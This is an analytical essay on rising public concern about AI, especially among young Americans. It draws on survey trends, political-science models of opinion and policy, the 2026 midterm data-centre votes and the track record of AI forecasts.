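Critics of AI alarm compare it to very different earlier scares. The flyingpenguin blogger compares it to the panic over satanic cults, and Goldberg to the one over Dungeons & Dragons. The Daily Beast's *The social media panic mongers have pivoted to AI* describes it as a repeat of the alarm about social media. Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, treats predictions of AI doom as hype and likens them to fears about the Y2K bug, but still worries that AI will give governments or companies control over what people believe.

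Investigators looked for satanic cults and didn't find them, so anyone who accepts the comparison between worry about AI and the panic over cults has already accepted that the danger from AI is imaginary. The comparison is more useful for the narrower purpose of examining how a claim passes from an expert to a reporter and back. The flyingpenguin blogger quotes Lanning's advice that investigators should be neither believers nor disbelievers. Following that advice would mean checking the claims about AI before deciding that they are like the claims about cults.

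The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* also calls the worry a panic, but it compares AI to nuclear power, a technology with real hazards. It blames regulation for the decline of American reactor building and warns that it could hold back AI too. That history is doubtful, since reactor orders had stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island. But the comparison raises more useful questions, such as how likely an accident is, which precautions are worth taking, and what a country loses by holding back.

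Nuclear power is the closer precedent for AI in general, because nobody disputes that the technology exists, it has obvious uses, and people other than its owners bear some of the risk. For worries about jobs, earlier fears about computers are a closer precedent still. But the nuclear comparison depends on people being able to learn from serious accidents. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, engineers studied what had gone wrong and made other reactors safer. People who fear extinction from AI think the first serious accident might leave nobody to learn from it.

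## What does rising worry predict?

Rising worry about AI is most useful for predicting what politicians will campaign on. It hasn't kept young Americans from using chatbots, and it's too early to know whether they will still be worried in their forties. It is also very weak evidence about whether the harm they fear will happen, because worry isn't a forecast, and even a good forecast of AI's future abilities doesn't show how much harm AI will cause.

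### Will the worry last?

Among people under 30, the share who are more concerned than excited about AI rose by 8 points in each of the past two years. At that pace it would pass 100% early in 2032, so the rise has to slow, but the trend can't show when that will happen or whether worry will then fall.

Researchers distinguish three kinds of change in a series like this one, and each implies a different future. An age effect comes from people's stage of life. For example, 22-year-olds may worry about AI because they are looking for a first job. If so, today's young adults would worry less once they had careers, but new 22-year-olds would replace them and Pew's figure for under-30s would stay high.

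A period effect comes from events, such as the release of ChatGPT, and can fade when events change, as American high-school seniors' fear of nuclear war did after 1986. A cohort effect is a difference between generations that lasts as they age. If the rise in worry is a cohort effect, people born around 2000 will still be worried at 50, and worry among all adults will rise slowly as they replace older people.

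It is hard to separate the three because they are tied together by simple arithmetic:

year of survey = year of birth + age

If everyone's worry rises by one point a year, that could be a period effect of the same size. The same numbers would appear if worry grew by one point with each year of age and was also one point higher for each later year of birth. No statistical method can distinguish these explanations without an assumption from outside the data.

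Turnover among "adults under 30" is a further complication. About 4.6 years passed between Pew's surveys of November 2021 and June 2026, so people in about 38% of the 2026 group's age range (4.6 of 12 years) were too young for Pew to survey in 2021. About as many people turned 30 and left the group.

The figures that McClain and Park published allow a test of whether this turnover alone could explain the rise from 31% to 55%. Suppose that the 62% who were already adults in 2021 were as worried as the rest of their age group then, and never changed their minds. The share w of worried people among the newcomers would have to satisfy

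0.62 × 31 + 0.38 × w = 55

which gives 94%. No survey has found anything like that level of concern among people in their early twenties. For the latest year the result is impossible. Only one birth year in twelve was new between June 2025 and June 2026, and 143% of them would have had to be worried to lift the average from 47% to 55%. So unless sampling error produced most of the rise, many young people must have changed their minds.

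Following the same birth years gives a similar result. People who were 18 to 29 in 2021 were about 22 to 34 in 2026, so they fell into two age groups, in which 55% and 51% are more concerned than excited. Their own figure is probably between those, at least 20 points higher than in 2021. Growing five years older explains little of that rise, since the figure for people aged 30 to 49 was only 3 points higher than for under-30s in 2021. Events since then are the most likely cause. But events that affected everyone equally would have changed the figure in every age group, and since 2024 only young people have become much more worried. Something must have affected them more than older people, either because they are at the start of working life or because of when they were born.

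Older research gives some reason to expect young people's opinions of AI to become more stable as they age. In 1989 the psychologists Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin used surveys that had interviewed the same Americans repeatedly to compare the stability of political attitudes at different ages, and found that attitudes changed most among the youngest adults. If opinions of AI follow the same pattern, young people may well change their minds again in the next few years, but the views they hold in their thirties could last.

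Better data would help narrow this down. Some people on Pew's panel answered the balance question in more than one year, so Pew could count how many became more worried and how many became less worried. It could also publish results by year of birth rather than by fixed age band. A survey that questions a new class of 18-year-olds every year, as the one on nuclear war did, would hold age constant. Separating a cohort effect from an age effect will still take time, because today's 22-year-olds have to reach 35 first.

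### Will people use AI less?

Chatbot use and concern about AI have both risen among under-30s since 2024, so their reasons for using chatbots have evidently outweighed their growing worry so far.

Worry may still have slowed the growth in use. Daily use among Gen Z grew by only 3 points between Gallup's last two surveys, which could be chance. A better test would be whether people who become more worried between two surveys go on to use AI less than people who don't. But that test wouldn't work for people who have no choice about using AI. An employee whose company adopts an AI system will probably use it, worried or not, just as most Americans who disliked nuclear power kept buying electricity that came partly from reactors.

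Opposing a data centre requires much less sacrifice than giving up a chatbot. Someone can vote to keep a data centre out of their town and still use ChatGPT, which will run on computers somewhere else. People who worry about AI but find it useful may therefore be more likely to act on that worry by voting than by giving up AI products.

### Will policy change?

#### What research on public opinion predicts

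In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro looked at American poll questions repeated between 1935 and 1979. They found 357 significant shifts in opinion, usually of at least 6 points, and checked how government policy had changed by a year after each shift. Policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases and in the opposite direction in 22%. It hadn't changed in 33%, and they couldn't classify the rest. So when policy moved, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected by chance. After opinion shifts of 20 points or more, that share was about nine in ten.

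The 24-point rise in worry among under-30s would be a large shift by this standard, but Page and Shapiro studied national opinion, and concern among all adults has hardly changed since 2023. They also compared policy with what people wanted the government to do, whereas Pew's balance question measures a feeling. Agreement between opinion and policy doesn't show that opinion came first, because politicians also persuade voters, and a single event can influence both.

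The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about how long public pressure would last. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he described an "issue-attention cycle". At first, only specialists care about a problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They lose interest and turn to another issue.

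Downs expected this pattern for problems that don't hurt most people directly, that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and that stop being exciting. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well, since few people say they have lost a job to it and many find it useful. It fits the third poorly, because companies keep releasing more capable systems, giving reporters new material. Downs also pointed out that agencies and laws created while an issue is prominent usually outlast the public's interest, so a short burst of worry could have a long effect on policy if it comes while a legislature is ready to act.

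Christopher Wlezien, another political scientist, showed why worry can seem to fade after a government responds. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), he wrote the relationship as

R = P* − P

where P* is how much of a policy the public wants, P is how much it has, and R is how much more it would like. Most polls measure R, because they ask whether the government is doing too much or too little. Suppose the public wants rules on AI with a strictness of 7 out of 10 and has rules with a strictness of 3. If Congress raises the strictness to 6, demand for more falls from 4 to 1, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. Defence spending is a real example. More than half of Americans said in 1980 that the country spent too little on defence, but only about three in ten said so in 1982, after spending had begun to rise.

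Pew's question about the pace of AI is of this kind. If the share who say AI is advancing too quickly fell from 63% to 45% after a strict new law, the law might have satisfied people without making them feel any safer about the technology. The share could also rise because companies sped up while the public's preferred pace stayed the same. But people can respond to a law only if they notice it, so Wlezien's account works best for issues the public follows.

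#### How much does AI matter to voters?

Most of the evidence on AI's salience comes from the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections, and the figures range from almost nobody to a majority:

| Question | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most important issue facing the country | NBC News, October 2026 | 3% named AI data centres |
| Two most important issues | Jain's survey, 2026 | 6% named AI |
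| Factors in the respondent's vote | NBC exit poll, November 2026 | 56% called AI data centres a crucial or major factor |

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that people were wrong to dismiss data centres because only 3% of respondents named them as the most important issue. The exit poll does support a higher estimate, with 56% of voters calling data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the two results don't conflict, because a respondent can name only one most important issue but any number of major factors. If the two samples held similar views, about 95% of the voters who called data centres a crucial or major factor would have put another issue first ((56 − 3) / 56).

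The exit poll probably overstates how much people thought about data centres, because it named them. As with the surveys on nuclear war, people may call something important when asked about it, even if they wouldn't have brought it up. It is also unclear how far the 56% applies to AI itself. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the political organisation Higher Ground Institute, describes the question as covering "AI and data centers", whereas Reason describes it as being about AI data centres. Someone angry about an electricity bill could call data centres a major factor without having any opinion of chatbots.

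Voters ranked other issues above AI. About four in ten told the Associated Press that the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). In a Pew survey, 84% of registered voters said the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). Gallup's October survey found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were among voters' top priorities (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

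#### The vote against data centres

Opposition to data centres is broader than worry about AI in general. In the October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, about two thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the United States, ABC News reports, and even more opposed having one in their own community. In the same poll, 57% called AI bad for society, including 17% who called it extremely bad. Gallup found in May that seven in ten opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

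In November, people in dozens of towns and counties voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, most of which proposed bans, temporary halts or tighter rules. Opponents of data centres won all but one of the votes according to Gage and to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), and all but two according to Reason. A vote like this is much better evidence of commitment than an answer to a pollster, because it has consequences. But measures tend to reach the ballot where residents are already angry enough to organise, so the results don't show how a typical town would have voted.

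They also show only part of what people think about AI. According to Reason, voters worry most that data centres could raise electricity prices. Another concern, the environment, has grown over the past year, according to a September poll described in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). A technology that used a tenth of the electricity might meet much less local resistance and still eliminate just as many jobs.

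#### Did AI decide the midterms?

Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, calls AI a "newly prominent issue" and says candidates of both parties campaigned on it, citing lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report that Merchant quotes.

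Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the newsletter Transformer, that AI didn't decide votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Two days later, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) added in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and anger about corruption. Chow (2026) gives AI a larger role in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writing that opposition to data centres helped to shape key races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

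The exit polls support Hashim's view. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. But most Republicans opposed one too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, because party loyalty or some other issue mattered more to them.

Opposition to President Trump was also an obvious alternative explanation for the result. About a month before the election, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 30% of Americans approved of his performance and that 44% of registered voters saw their vote as one against him.

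Newsweek's evidence for a larger effect is weaker than it looks. The magazine rated members of Congress on their support for AI, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by the next day to have lost (87%) were rated "boosters". That figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, then on average 12 of every 15 losers would be boosters even if no voter cared about AI.

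Reason reports, by contrast, that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their campaign advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Democrats had little to gain because Republicans had also turned against data centres. Democrats may also have used these advertisements more in districts that were hard to win. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations from the possibility that the message didn't work.

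The answer isn't clear from campaign spending either. By Gage's count, groups that favour rapid AI development had spent $27.9 million on the elections, and groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry had spent $44.4 million. The industry's critics therefore had more money on their side when they won.

An issue can change policy without deciding an election, and more than 30 of the local measures have already passed. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors to expect temporary bans that could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity.

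So far there are only predictions about federal action. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January, with hearings and subpoenas. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a hoax, could veto it. Overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate, 12 more than the 55 seats WilmerHale credits to the Democrats.

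All these results cover voters of every age. Under-30s are a small part of the electorate and usually vote at lower rates than older people, so candidates probably responded more to worries that the young share with their parents than to the recent rise in worry among the young.

#### Which worries move people to act?

People seem more willing to act on dangers close to their own lives than on the largest ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. In June 2025 the researchers also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health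 or unemployment.

Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously and want the public to press for stricter rules, which makes their finding that warnings about extinction did not work more believable. But a message test measures how people respond to a text, and many who find a message convincing never act on it. Internet searches give some evidence of behaviour. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several prominent warnings about extinction, then increased in late August 2025 after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots.

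The researchers say some messages did badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The test doesn't show which of these reasons is correct. None of them easily explains why nuclear war frightened many people who had never experienced it. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that in 1983 millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That can't explain the fear among American high-school seniors, who were born in the 1960s.

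Candidates in the 2026 campaign chose to talk about jobs, bills and children, which fits the main finding. So the worries that most influence policy aren't necessarily about the most serious dangers. A government that follows public concern might limit data centres before it requires any testing of powerful models, even if the models turn out to be far more dangerous.

### Will the feared harm come?

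In 2026, 55% of young adults said they were "more concerned than excited" about AI. That answer describes a feeling. It isn't a forecast that people can later check, because it doesn't specify what will happen or by when. Even if AI brings 20 years of prosperity, those young adults will have reported their feelings accurately, and their concern may have been reasonable, since real risks often don't lead to harm.

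Even questions about risk are hard to score. In the October poll, ABC News reports, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without it. But "high" could mean 20% to one respondent and 80% to another, and the poll didn't define "many" jobs. Pew's question about whether there will be fewer jobs in 20 years is closer to a forecast, although Pew didn't ask how many fewer or how confident people were.

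The number of worried people adds less information than one might think. Averaging many guesses works well when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes cancel out. But young adults mostly learn about AI's future from the same news and social media, so if those sources exaggerate or understate the danger, polling more people won't correct the error. Earlier cases don't give a general rule either. The major year-2000 computer failure feared in the United States didn't happen, but a serious reactor accident, also feared, happened at Chernobyl.

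Some checkable forecasts about AI have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey in which people predicted the best AI scores on several tests by the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, respondents expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. The largest error was on a test of hacking, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. However, forecasts that are accurate over one year can still fall far behind over two.

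All else being equal, faster progress leaves less time to prepare, so an underestimate like the one on hacking is a reason to distrust any reassurance that depends on AI improving slowly. But it doesn't prove that the people who made it worry too little. For a capable system to cause harm, someone has to use it in a way that could do damage, and safeguards have to be missing or fail. People can overestimate or underestimate the chance of each.

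Suppose someone in early 2025 expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to do 10% of office work and employers would have cut 10% of office jobs as a result. If AI can do 40% of the work but employers have cut only 1% of the jobs, this person underestimated the technology by a factor of four and overestimated the harm by a factor of ten. With other numbers, both guesses could be too low. More capable AI would also bring larger benefits, such as new medicines, so it would be a reason for more hope as well as more worry.

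Pollsters could make their surveys more useful as predictions by asking for probabilities and dates. For example, they could ask how likely it is that fewer Americans aged 22 to 25 will have jobs in 2030 than in 2026. The answers could still be wrong, but by 2031 researchers could measure by how much, and check whether the people who worried most had made the best forecasts.
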